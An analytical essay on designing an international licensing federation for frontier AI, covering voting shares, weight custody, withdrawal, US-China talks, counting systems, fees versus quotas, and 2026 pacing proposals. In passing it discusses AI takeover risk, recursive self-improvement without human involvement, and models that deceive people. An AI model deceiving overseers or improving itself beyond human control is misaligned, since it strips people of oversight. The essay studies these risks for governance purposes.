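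Forethought's numbers resemble the interim version. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Countries that neither attack members nor train frontier models without permission would share 10 per cent. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

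The two-thirds vote is a weaker check than it looks. Companies and individuals could buy equity but could not vote. If they bought 22 of the 23 points on sale, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 of 78 points, exactly two-thirds, and would need no other country's votes. Only the rule about six founders would restrain it. The draft treaty in Forethought's newsletter version omits that rule and requires only two-thirds of the vote share.

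Forethought defends American control mainly by arguing that it is feasible. If the United States is likely to dominate AI anyway, allies gain something from even a limited say. Because the scheme would require little of the United States, even threats that were not very credible might let its allies persuade it to join. A small founding group could also reach agreement faster than a large one. These points fit the early history of Intelsat, and the draft treaty copies Intelsat's two-stage design. The first arrangement would be provisional, and the members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

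But Intelsat's members needed one another in a way that AI powers may not. A telephone call across the Atlantic needed a ground station at each end, so Comsat had nothing to sell without foreign partners. One country can train and use an AI system by itself. The allies' bargaining power would have to come from what they supply, such as Dutch machines for making chips, Taiwanese and South Korean factories, British and Canadian researchers, or cheap electricity. Belfield thinks the allies could threaten to put these into a project of their own. He also recognises that Washington might doubt the threat, because the East Asian suppliers rely on the United States for defence against China.

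The two-stage design is also riskier for AI. The United States could accept a smaller vote in a satellite network without giving up much. A government that held a majority when its project produced AGI would have far more to lose from a second round of negotiations, and its partners would have less to threaten it with. A footnote to the newsletter version of the note already expressed more hesitation about the whole project. It described a milder expected acceleration from AI that improves its own software, and a greater chance that ordinary commercial incentives would make AI systems safe.

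A licensing federation would do better to copy the later Intelsat, which capped any one member's vote and let nearly all the members together overrule the largest. Both rules would suit a body that has to license companies in several states. Tying votes to use would suit it badly, because the state whose companies ran the most AI would have the most say over the limits on AI.

### The state where the data centre stands

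Voting rights are worth little to a member if another member can send soldiers to the data centre. Half of the computing for Forethought's proposed project would be in the United States, which might take full control of the data centres after creating AGI. Forethought therefore proposes kill switches that the leaders of all the founding members could access, though it concedes that the United States might refuse. A milder version would give each founder its own fraction of the chips and the power to destroy only those, so the host state would keep the chips it owned.

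The project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless six of the nine agreed. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing, which hides the key as a point on a randomly chosen curve and gives each founder a different point on it. If the curve is of the right kind, any six founders can combine their points to redraw it and find the key, but five can learn nothing about the key.

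This protects weights best while they are in storage and nobody is using the system. To run the system, an operator must decrypt the weights and load them onto chips, which are in some country's territory. If that country seized the building while the system was running, it might get a complete copy of the weights, unless the hardware itself kept them encrypted and could resist people with unlimited time to take it apart.

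Belfield would put all the partnership's clusters in the United States, protected by American security agencies. This may be the best defense against foreign spies, but it leaves the allies dependent on American goodwill. He ranks the allied partnership above private and purely national projects on legitimacy, safety and resistance to misuse, but second to a national project on security and last on feasibility.

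Plan A deals with the problem by making the United States and China vulnerable to each other. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips would need regular encrypted messages from China to keep working. If either government broke the agreement, the other could disable its computing but would lose its own. The plan's name for this is "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

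Mongolia's own government would have one of the world's most valuable collections of machinery on its territory, and two much stronger neighbours, China and Russia. Singapore would be in a similar position as host to MAGIC. A neutral host may not want to take the systems, but it would still control the roads, the power supply and the police, and larger states would have strong reasons to pressure it.

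Suppose that two of the three makers in the invented federation of six states have their data centres in the same country. The other five governments could spread the eight systems more widely so that no single host held them all, but they would then have more sites to guard and more staff to vet. They could also keep the weights encrypted except during licensed experiments, which is more practical for a research scheme than for a commercial service that answers customers all day.

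### Vetoes and deadlock

Governments seldom let others decide matters that affect their survival, so most members would probably ask for a veto. Belfield considers three familiar voting systems: unanimity, one vote per state, and votes weighted by financial contribution, as in the International Monetary Fund. He thinks all three would risk either deadlock or the United States being outvoted, and that the US government would accept neither. In his plan, the allies would have no votes, but they could object and, if unhappy enough, leave with their money and resources.

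The effect of a veto depends on what happens when the licensing body's members fail to agree. A deadlock stops new systems if every licence needs unanimous support, but it lets a dangerous system keep running if withdrawing a licence requires unanimity. A cautious federation would make it easier to stop a system than to approve one. But a state with no companies building these systems could still hold up a licence to win concessions on something else, such as trade. Requiring unanimity only for changes to the basic rules, and a large majority for each licence, would reduce this temptation.

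Plan A leaves the decision process mostly to bargaining. This is the first objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a long critique of the scenario that quotes an episode set in 2031. A Chinese company makes progress on AI that learns on the job. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, but American regulators find it frightening, because safety tests on a finished system would mean less if it could later acquire new abilities. The two presidents argue, threaten each other and eventually agree on a ban. In general, the governments prohibit practices that most nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

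The critic answers that states normally sign agreements to replace such contests with something more predictable. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for example, is supposed to produce different outcomes from those that power alone would produce. Under Plan A, each government would give its main rival the means to cripple its economy. Before signing, it would want to know how the two would settle disputes without using those means. The critic suspects that the plan lacks a procedure for this because one that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want to give smaller countries the deciding vote.

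One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better proposal. He argued that open research and the threat of mutual destruction would improve significantly on the present situation, even if governments had to handle each dispute as it came. That is a fair answer to someone who compares the plan with no agreement, but it does less to explain why a cautious government would sign.

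Another participant in the same discussion objected that every plan limiting the power of the governments and companies in charge has a nearly identical version without those limits, which the people in charge would prefer. The reply was that concentration of power comes in degrees, and that a consortium of several governments, some of them real democracies, would be much less bad than one global dictator. The objection still applies to a licensing federation, whose members might agree among themselves to drop the protections for everyone else. Those protections would be harder to drop if a single dissenting member could enforce them, perhaps through a court.

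### Leaving with the know-how

A government that leaves a federation can hand back chips, but its scientists will remember what they learned. The first atomic bomb project is a precedent. Belfield recounts that Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American effort, and that after the war the United States kept them out of its decisions and denied them the bomb. The secrecy rules in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 helped cut off their access. Britain still had scientists who had worked on the project, and it tested its own bomb in October 1952.

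Hausenloy and colleagues would bind MAGIC's scientists with secrecy agreements backed by prison terms, and forbid them to work on similar projects afterwards. These rules work only where a court will enforce them. If a scientist's own government withdrew and asked the scientist to help with a national project, it would be unlikely to prosecute the scientist for agreeing.

Treaties usually permit withdrawal, and governments use that right. The *Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a draft AI treaty published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites the 191-party Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. That treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. Astral Codex Ten expects Plan A to end eventually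 too, citing the short-lived 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran and New START, the US-Russian nuclear arms treaty that Russia suspended in 2023 and that expired in 2026. On this view, members should try to get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

A collapse might leave the world worse off than if there had been no agreement. Forethought compares the chips that pile up under Plan A to dry tinder. While the deal lasts, governments limit the use of a growing stock of chips, and if it ends, they can put all of them into a race at once. How much risk this adds depends on how dangerous a race would have been without a deal. If an uncontrolled race is already 99 per cent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster cannot add much risk, but the stockpile could add a great deal if the chance is 10 per cent and a shortage of chips would otherwise have kept progress slow.

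Plan A again relies on mutually assured compute destruction, under which a country that broke the deal would lose its stockpile. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that this would work as well as nuclear deterrence. Both sides know that radar can detect a missile launch, but no instrument can show as clearly that a rival is close to superintelligence, and experts would disagree about the evidence. A government might also destroy its rival's computing for an unrelated reason. For instance, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, China might gain from a strike that disabled both countries' data centres.

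Plan A also requires makers to publish their research methods. If every method is public, a state gains no new knowledge by withdrawing, but everyone outside the scheme has the same knowledge as its members. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project announcement, one reader argued instead for secrecy, with security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for spreading advances. Another asked how an agreement could survive if the American and Chinese governments both knew a very efficient method and could each use it in secret. The first reader had no real solution and mainly hoped to gain time. One of the scenario's authors thought such restrictions might help but would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

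A licensing federation probably could not avoid secrecy within the group, because private companies with trade secrets would build its AI systems. The remaining members would then have to rely on what a departing state still needs from them, mainly chips and access to later systems. This leverage is stronger when AI advances quickly, because the departing state's copy of an existing system soon becomes outdated. If the federation succeeds in slowing progress, that copy will stay near the frontier for longer, and the threat of losing access to the next system will be weaker.

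### Makers outside the federation

A licence binds only companies in the member states. The plans therefore combine rewards for outsiders with penalties. Forethought's plan would give a non-member in good standing cheap access to AI models, trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. Countries that trained frontier models without permission would lose all AI-related trade. MAGIC's members would stop exporting AI chips and chip-making equipment to states that had not signed or did not comply. The coalition proposed by MIRI researchers would also try to make membership more attractive than staying independent.

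These penalties work best on countries that have no alternative supplier, and middle-sized powers may try to create one. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that a group of such countries share computing and research, including the expensive first stage of training, and pursue methods that do not require them to match the scale of others. It argues that they could then keep their sovereignty and sell reliable AI to industries that need control over their tools. If a US-led federation already existed, the members of this partnership would be unlicensed, government-backed developers. A federation formed first by the middle powers would instead leave the largest developers outside it.

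Published weights are even harder to control. After a leak like LLaMA's, a federation could not recall the copies or count the instances running on them. It could forbid its own makers to publish weights, as Plan A would for advanced models. But a maker in a non-member state could still publish a system, and researchers and companies inside the federation could download it instead of applying for a licensed one. The federation could consider such systems when setting its limits, since restricting research on a licensed system achieves little if a stronger one is freely available.

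The third objection in *Is it Actually a Deal?* is that the ban on publishing advanced weights would reduce privacy. People who could not run a strong system on their own machines would have to use data centres, and under Plan A governments could physically tap those centres and read what passes through them. The plan reserves a small share of computing for services that keep no record of a customer's requests. Worldwide, services with a full guarantee could use the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips and those with a partial guarantee 100 million, compared with 100 billion for services with none. The critic sees nothing to stop governments from dropping even these guarantees.

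The author who replied thought surveillance would be worse under most alternatives, which would have fewer AI companies in fewer countries and less public knowledge of how those companies train their systems. He also said Plan A would still work tolerably without the ban on open weights and with far more private computing. When another reader warned that terrorists would then engineer pandemics, an author agreed that this would probably happen eventually, but hoped better defences would prevent the worst. This concession suggests that even supporters of tight control are unsure how much a licensing scheme depends on keeping weights secret.

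### The United States and China

The plans disagree about whether China, the hardest outsider to ignore, could become a member. Belfield would keep it out because of the risk of espionage. Forethought would invite it to buy equity but not to be a founder. MAGIC, the draft *International Agreement* and Plan A all rely on the United States and China to lead.

Plan A assumes that China would accept because it is behind. As Astral Codex Ten puts it, an enforced tie is attractive to a government that expects to lose. The critic in *Is it Actually a Deal?* estimated the American lead at about eight months and was unsure whether it would grow. China already leads in areas including batteries, electricity generation and industrial robots, and a confident government might see no need for such an intrusive agreement. Plan A's author accepted that the argument would be much weaker if China caught up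 or failed to see that a gap of a few months could be fatal. He added that the United States would then have more reason to want a deal, since the side falling behind usually does.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, doubts that better information would persuade China. Its leaders might understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI in a consortium that exposed their research, restricted their military and weakened the Communist Party. He argues that inspection can show that each side is keeping a bargain, but cannot make a government accept terms it finds unacceptable. This objection is stronger than the one about the size of the lead, because it would hold even if China were far behind.

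Some proposals try to avoid the need for governments to sign an agreement or share a vote. *5 Plan A scenarios* describes a form of deterrence, proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in which each country may act forcefully against a rival that seems to be approaching superintelligence. But each government would still have to judge from uncertain evidence how close its rival was, and a mistake could start a war.

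Official contact between the United States and China on AI has so far been modest. Their first government talks on the subject followed a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi in November 2023. According to PBS's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China*, the Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI and Beijing objected to American restrictions. Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019, and each side has published reports on AI terminology. Shared definitions would help any later licensing scheme, since both sides would need to mean the same thing by "training run" or "advanced system".

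Before President Trump met Xi in Beijing in May 2026, analysts thought China was unlikely to accept significant limits on AI, according to Semafor's *AI tensions loom over Trump-Xi meeting*. The month before, Anthropic had refused to give Beijing access to a new model that the company considered too risky to release. Trump said after the summit that he and Xi had discussed "standard guardrails", but Gizmodo's *Trump Says He Discussed ‘Standard’ AI Safety Guardrails With Xi* pointed out that no standard guardrails existed, even within the United States. Also in May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggested a more limited agenda. The two sides would compare ways of organising red teams, which try to make a model misbehave before its release, with clear limits on what they revealed.

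The governments went a little further in September, after another summit. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next exchange due by November, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement called the dialogue simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A channel for incidents could help prevent a misunderstanding after an accident or an attack by runaway software, but it falls far short of a common body that could refuse a licence to an American or a Chinese company.

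Some people in China support going further. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements in favour of cooperation, including some from leading figures at the national AI safety institute founded in June 2025. One of them, the computer scientist Andrew Yao, has warned of existential risks and of models that deceive people. MIRI campaigns for an international halt and chose the statements to show that one is possible, so the statements are better evidence of concern among scientists than of government policy.

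Each government has also tried to lead on its own terms. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote, according to Pekingnology, that the real danger to AI safety was letting any other nation set the global standard. *The dark forest of AI cooperation* (2026) reports that 29 countries joined the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in 2026. Many potential members of a US-led licensing federation might therefore already belong to a rival group. If China supplied them with chips and models, cutting them off from American ones would be a much weaker penalty.

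## How would the yearly number be set and shared out?

A limit of eight systems a year means little until the licensing body decides what counts toward it. Besides building systems from scratch, makers train old models further, train small models on the outputs of large ones, and combine existing models. If the licensing body ignores these methods, much of the work falls outside the limit, but if it counts every change to the weights, makers could reach the limit in a few weeks.

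### What counts as one system

Suppose that in one year the three makers in the invented federation start six training runs from scratch and give three of last year's systems a long second period of training. They train five small models on answers from larger ones (distillation) and make two merged models by averaging the weights of existing ones. They do forty short rounds of fine-tuning, for example to teach a system the vocabulary of a chemistry laboratory.

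| What uses up a place | Systems counted | Against a limit of eight |
|---|---|---|
| New training runs only | 6 | Two places left |
| The above and long further training | 9 | One too many |
| The above and distilled models | 14 | Six too many |
| The above and merged models | 16 | Eight too many |
| Any change to the weights | 56 | 48 too many |

The makers do the same work in every row. New training runs are the easiest to count because they need large data centres, but if only new runs are counted, a maker has a reason never to finish one. It could save the weights, let researchers use them, and resume training the next year as part of the same run.

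It would also miss progress that comes after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won’t* explains that OpenAI's spending on post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to reason through problems, had grown much faster than its spending on pretraining. OpenAI could therefore release a better model that took less computation to train than an earlier one.

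A distilled model is a separate set of weights that someone could steal, and its small size makes it easier for a thief to run. That is a reason to count each one as a full place in the yearly number, though doing so seems harsh because distilled models cost little to make and are often weaker than the original model. Merging models takes so little computation that it would never reach a threshold based on training operations.

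The licensing body could instead judge a modification by how much it improves the system. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal for a US licensing agency by the campaign group ControlAI, would automatically approve an application that is substantially similar to an existing licence and brings no significant gain in capability. By the same logic, a modified system could need a new place in the yearly number only if tests showed a significant gain. The tests would have to compare it with the system as first licensed. If they compared it with the previous version and the threshold were 5 per cent, a company could improve a system by 4 per cent ten times in a row, for a total gain of 48 per cent, without using another place.

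The most workable rule is probably to count each new training run, along with any further training that exceeds a set fraction of the original computation or produces a significant gain. Distilled and merged models would all go on a register, but they would count toward the limit only if they outperformed the models they were made from. The example would then have nine systems, so the makers would have to drop one project.

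### Capability under a fixed count

Even a good definition would not stop the eight systems from becoming more capable each year. Suppose makers train each system with 10^26 operations, and a year later better algorithms make each operation three times as useful. The same number of operations would then achieve what once took 3 × 10^26, an adjusted figure that researchers call effective compute. The eight systems' total effective compute would rise from 8 × 10^26 to 2.4 × 10^27 with no new chips and no breach of the limit.

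The actual rate of improvement is uncertain, and small differences add up quickly.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| 3 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| 5 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times |

The rate may also be rising. A graph published by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, shows pretraining results improving much faster over the past year or so (discussed in Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026, *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*).

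Makers would probably respond to a limit on numbers by making each system larger. Similarly, after Japan agreed in 1981 to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year, Japanese companies began sending larger and better-equipped models. An AI maker allowed to build three systems would have a strong incentive to put as much computation as it could afford into each one, and might drop the small, specialised systems that some researchers would find most useful.

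The count also leaves out how much each system is used. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering work, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*. Each agent is an instance of a system, given a task and some tools, so one licensed system could supply all 30,000.

### A fee or a fixed number

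The licensing body could drop the yearly number and charge a fee for each system, leaving makers to decide how many to build. *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), by the economist Martin Weitzman, analyzes when a regulator does better to fix a price and when to fix a quantity. With perfect information the two are equivalent, because the licensing body could choose the fee at which makers would build exactly eight systems. They differ when the licensing body is unsure how much a system is worth to the makers. If systems turn out to be worth more than expected, makers will build more than eight under a fee but only eight under a quota.

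Weitzman wrote his formula for a useful product that is costly to make. For a product that is valuable to its makers and harmful to others, it becomes:

Δ = σ² × (v − d) ÷ 2v²

Δ is the average yearly advantage of the fee over the quota. The variance σ² measures the uncertainty about a system's value to makers. Each further system is worth v less to makers than the one before and does d more damage. The fee is better if v is larger than d, and the quota is better if d is larger. The formula assumes that v and d are constant and that the licensing body sets the fee or the quota as well as it can with what it knows.

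For example, suppose each further system is worth €100 million less than the last, and the value of every system is equally likely to be €200 million above or below the forecast. If a fee leads makers to build eight systems on average, they would build ten in a good year and six in a bad one. If each further system does €400 million more damage than the one before, the quota is better by €600 million a year. If the damage grows by only €20 million per system, the fee is better by €160 million a year.

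The fact that one extra system could do enormous damage is not enough to justify a quota, because the formula depends on how fast the expected damage from each extra system rises, not on how large it is. Suppose each system, whether the first or the eighth, brings a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €1 trillion disaster. The expected damage is €1 billion for every system, so d is zero and a fee of €1 billion works better than a quota. The case for a quota is much stronger if the expected damage jumps past a certain number of systems, for instance if the licensing body can supervise eight properly but would lose track of all of them with a ninth.

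A quota is also preferable for AI because systems that turn out to be worth more than expected are probably more capable than expected, and more capable systems are likely to be more dangerous. A fee would therefore let makers build the most systems in the years when each one was most harmful. A licensing body would also struggle to set the right fee for a disaster that has never happened.

These arguments support limiting whatever causes the damage. If the danger comes mainly from capability, the federation should limit capability, or the computation that produces it, rather than set a quota of eight systems.

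### Choosing the number

A federation could start by estimating how many systems researchers need, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for research drugs. One good system might serve every laboratory, so the yearly number could be far below eight. Researchers would need several systems mainly to compare different designs or to avoid depending on a single maker.

The licensing body could also set the yearly number according to how many systems it can examine. If it had four teams of assessors and each team needed six months to examine a system, the limit would be eight a year. This limit would be easy to defend and revise because it would rise only when the body hired and trained more people, but being able to examine eight systems a year does not mean that eight systems are safe.

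A third method is to decide how much risk is acceptable and divide it among the systems. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest that outside assessors could enforce a maximum level of risk, for example less than 1 per cent existential risk per month for a company. Existential risk means the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. A company that used its full allowance every month would still create a risk of about 11 per cent over a year.

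If the federation accepted a total risk of 1 per cent a year and assessors put the risk of each system at 0.2 per cent, it could allow five systems. If each system's true risk were 1 per cent, it could allow only one. Nobody can yet estimate such risks accurately enough to tell 0.2 per cent from 1 per cent. Lifland and colleagues consider a well-run version of this approach the ideal, but warn that its subjective judgements make it more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

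How the licensing body is funded could also affect the number. ControlAI suggests that companies might pay for their regulator through fees, as drug companies do in the United States. A licensing body that charged for each licence would lose income whenever it lowered the yearly number.

### Sharing out the licences

Suppose the licensing body decides that companies may build eight systems this year. Last year the three existing makers, A, B and C, built five, two and one, and now a fourth company has applied.

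An auction gives the places to the highest bidders. The United Kingdom sold five licences for third-generation mobile networks this way in 2000 and raised about £22.5 billion. It reserved one for a company that did not already run a British network, because an existing operator would pay extra to keep a competitor out. Maker A would have the same motive. An auction also rewards expected profit, which is a poor guide to the value of research. In a research-only scheme, the highest bidder might be the company most confident of getting round the ban on commercial use.

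Choosing on merit fits the purpose better. The licensing body could compare applicants' research plans, security and safety records, and could leave some of the eight places empty if too few applications were good enough. But comparisons are slow and easy to dispute. The US Federal Communications Commission used to hold hearings to choose between applicants for radio and mobile licences, and the delays were so long that Congress allowed lotteries in 1981 and auctions in 1993. Choosing on merit also tends to favour companies that already have a record.

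Established companies may influence the criteria too. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for new AI laws in November 2026, the start-up founder Brivael Le Pogam objected that rules aimed at companies with large legal teams would let those companies write the rules and shut out everyone else. He also said nobody had explained how to keep the regulator in check, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei's proposals do not limit the number of companies, so the objection applies more strongly to a scheme with eight places.

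Equal shares would give all four companies two systems each. This is simple and helps the newcomer, but every further entrant reduces everyone's share, and with nine companies there would not be enough systems for one each. Companies would also have an incentive to split into several applicants, so the licensing body would have to treat companies under common ownership as one.

If the licensing body shared out places by past activity, A, B and C would keep their five, two and one places, and the newcomer would get nothing. European airports share out take-off and landing slots in roughly this way. An airline that uses a series of slots at least 80 per cent of the time normally keeps it for the next season, and newcomers have first claim on half of the slots left over. Airlines have sometimes flown nearly empty planes to protect their slots. An AI maker might train systems it did not need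 to keep its places, and companies would rush to build as many as possible before the scheme began.

Selection on merit, with a few fixed protections, looks like the best of these methods. The licensing body could reserve one place for a newcomer and limit each maker to three, which would also keep researchers from depending on one supplier. Competition law would still have to deal with makers that agreed with each other on what to build.

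Makers should not be able to sell their places. New York has limited the number of taxi permits since 1937, and by 2014 a single permit could cost more than $1 million. A maker that had paid that much for a place would resist an increase in the number of places and demand compensation if the federation reduced it.

### Limits on computation

ControlAI's proposal has no yearly number. It would create three kinds of licence, and any company that met the conditions could have one.

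- A developer would need a training licence for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, and would have to submit a plan for managing risks and shutting the system down.
- A cloud company or data centre would need a compute licence if it could perform more than 10^17 operations per second. It would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were.
- A company that built a product on a licensed model would need an application licence and would have to declare its purpose.

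The first two thresholds work together. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, so a data centre at the compute threshold has the computing power of about 100 of them. It would need more than three years to reach the training threshold, and the regulator would know about the site long before then. A developer could still spread a training run over several smaller sites.

ControlAI would also ban superintelligent systems and forbid AI systems from improving or developing other AI systems. Read literally, the second ban would outlaw much of what AI companies already do. According to Anthropic's September figures, its Claude models lead about 26 per cent of the company's research and development on new models, under human supervision.

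In Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes limiting computation directly, with a cap of 10^27 operations on the total computation that goes into a model's output and a cap of 10^20 operations per second on how fast a system runs. Companies would have to report any model above 10^25 operations or 10^18 operations per second. He would add licences that become stricter with capability, ranging from notification for the least capable systems to guarantees of safety and control, required before development, for the most capable.

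The cap on total computation removes some of the problems with counting individual systems. A maker could not avoid the cap by calling further training a modification, since those operations would count toward the same total. The speed cap covers use after training, which a yearly count leaves out. But the speed cap is high, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips at full speed. A group of 30,000 connected agents would stay within it if each used no more than three chips.

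Aguirre describes computation as an imperfect stand-in for capability, which is an imperfect stand-in for risk. Better algorithms would make a fixed cap less and less strict. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the federation would have to cut the cap from 10^27 operations to about 3.3 × 10^26 after one year and 1.1 × 10^26 after two to hold effective compute constant. Makers with expensive new data centres would fight each cut. He also expects that faster chips will bring ever smaller groups of machines under the rules, and that people will object to the surveillance.

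### The pacing proposals of 2026

In 2026 the debate moved from which systems to permit to how fast AI should advance. That summer, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for external evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies in democratic countries, and later an international effort that would include authoritarian governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI expressed support, though Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither had endorsed the full plan.

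The two governments that matter most were hostile to a slowdown. President Trump rejected it, and China's state-run Global Times called it an attempt to preserve American dominance, according to the newsletter writer Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

Proposals for pacing AI development rely on input limits, safety gates, speed limits or a mixture. Input limits restrict the resources used to make AI more capable. Safety gates stop a company at a certain point until it meets a standard. Speed limits make companies wait whether or not anyone has found a problem.

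#### Input limits

Lifland and colleagues proposed in August that US companies spend at least 70 per cent of their compute on serving customers and at least 25 per cent on safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for improving capabilities. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so they would gain little from hiding capabilities work in it, where competitors could read it. Auditors would therefore not have to judge whether a project was really about safety.

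In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (November 2026), Larsen and Dean proposed a simpler cap on the share of compute that a company may use for research and development to make AI more capable. In their example, a company uses 64 per cent of its compute for such work and 4 per cent for other research. Under their proposal, capability work would fall to 19 per cent and other research would rise to 11 per cent, with most of the rest serving customers. They estimate very roughly that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a rapid rise in capability driven by AI that improves AI) by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to negotiate something more lasting.

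In their unpaced example, other research takes 4 of the 68 percentage points that the imaginary company spends on research and development, or about 6 per cent of that spending. This is close to what Anthropic reported, which was that it spent about 6 per cent of its research compute on safety.

It is hard to define which work the cap covers. Larsen and Dean include any work that makes AI more capable, even safety research with that side effect, and admit there are many edge cases. Under the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen (2026), also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, companies would publish their allocation about every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps thirty randomly chosen projects from the permitted category. Outside auditors would check the records.

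A cap on a share also weakens as companies buy more chips. If the company in the example doubled its total compute every year, then after two years 15 per cent of the new total would equal 60 per cent of the old one, nearly as much as it used for capabilities before the cap. A federation that used this method would need to lower the percentage regularly or set the limit as a number of operations.

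#### Safety gates

Pachocki's proposal, published by OpenAI in late 2026, would have developers agree on common limits based partly on perplexity, and not cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour to a certain standard. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A lower score means better prediction, so the limit would be a minimum. To calculate perplexity, a tester averages the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the text fragments that actually came next, then raises e to that average. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain as someone choosing between ten equally likely fragments.

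This comes closer to capping capability than counting systems does, because a maker could not get round it with better algorithms. Pachocki himself named four problems: scores are hard to compare between companies, they do not correspond to particular dangerous abilities, they miss progress after pretraining, and nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

Larsen and colleagues think a shared set of test material could largely solve the first problem. They are more worried that a company might manipulate the score. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick. But if a company changed how it divides text into fragments, or trained its model for something other than predicting the next fragment, it could be unclear whether this was cheating. Existing pretrained models might also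 be good enough for post-training alone to produce an AI researcher better than any human. They still favour the limit as part of a wider set of rules, provided that someone independent enforces it.

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, relies on judgements by public authorities. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out the five principles he proposed for legislation. Companies would assess risk when they began training a frontier model, when they started using it internally and when they released it. The government or approved outside bodies would test and audit the models. Independent evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees, and new models would have to wait before they helped improve their successors. If a model reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards, an authority could stop its training or deployment.

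In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported the principles but doubted that risk assessments and tests would constrain companies. He could not see how to specify a risk report that xAI or Meta could not easily game. He also thought the AI companies had not given embedded evaluators the full access they had promised, partly to protect trade secrets. His criticism would apply to any licence based on a safety case, so a federation would need assessors who could run their own tests and refuse a licence based on the results.

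#### Speed limits

Amodei's waiting period would guard against recursive self-improvement with no human involvement. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, AI had not reached that point in June. Under the November proposal, a company that had trained a much more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the next generation, which would give people time to study it. The responsible agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has begun trialling a 14-day wait, during which the model may still do safety and security work.

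In August, Lifland and colleagues suggested a longer delay. Companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research.

The length of the wait greatly affects how many generations a maker can produce. Suppose each generation takes four months to build and needs the previous one's help from the start. Without a wait, a maker could produce three generations a year. A 14-day wait would reduce this to about 2.7, a 60-day wait to two, a 90-day wait to 1.7, and a nine-month wait to slightly less than one. The real effect would be smaller, because older models could continue the work in the meantime.

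Some researchers doubt that recursive self-improvement is a danger that needs preventing. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Giansiracusa accepted that AI was helping to write more code but saw no cause for concern, and Mark Riedl of the Georgia Institute of Technology dismissed recursive self-improvement as a "hype train". If they are right, a waiting period of two or three months would do little harm, but also little good, and a nine-month wait would be harder to justify.

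A yearly number works well with a speed limit, meaning a required wait between systems, because the danger depends partly on how the makers use their places. Eight systems of the same generation would let researchers compare designs. But if each of the eight helped to build the next, the last might be very different from anything the licensing body had approved in January. A required wait would limit how many systems could be built this way in a year.

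#### What builds up behind a limit

Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every way of slowing AI creates an overhang, a stock of unused resources or knowledge, such as the chips that would pile up under Plan A. Ways of slowing AI differ in what they leave unrestricted and in what accumulates.

| Limit | What can still make AI more capable | What builds up |
|---|---|---|
| Eight systems a year | Larger training runs, better algorithms, more instances | Designs that makers had no place to build |
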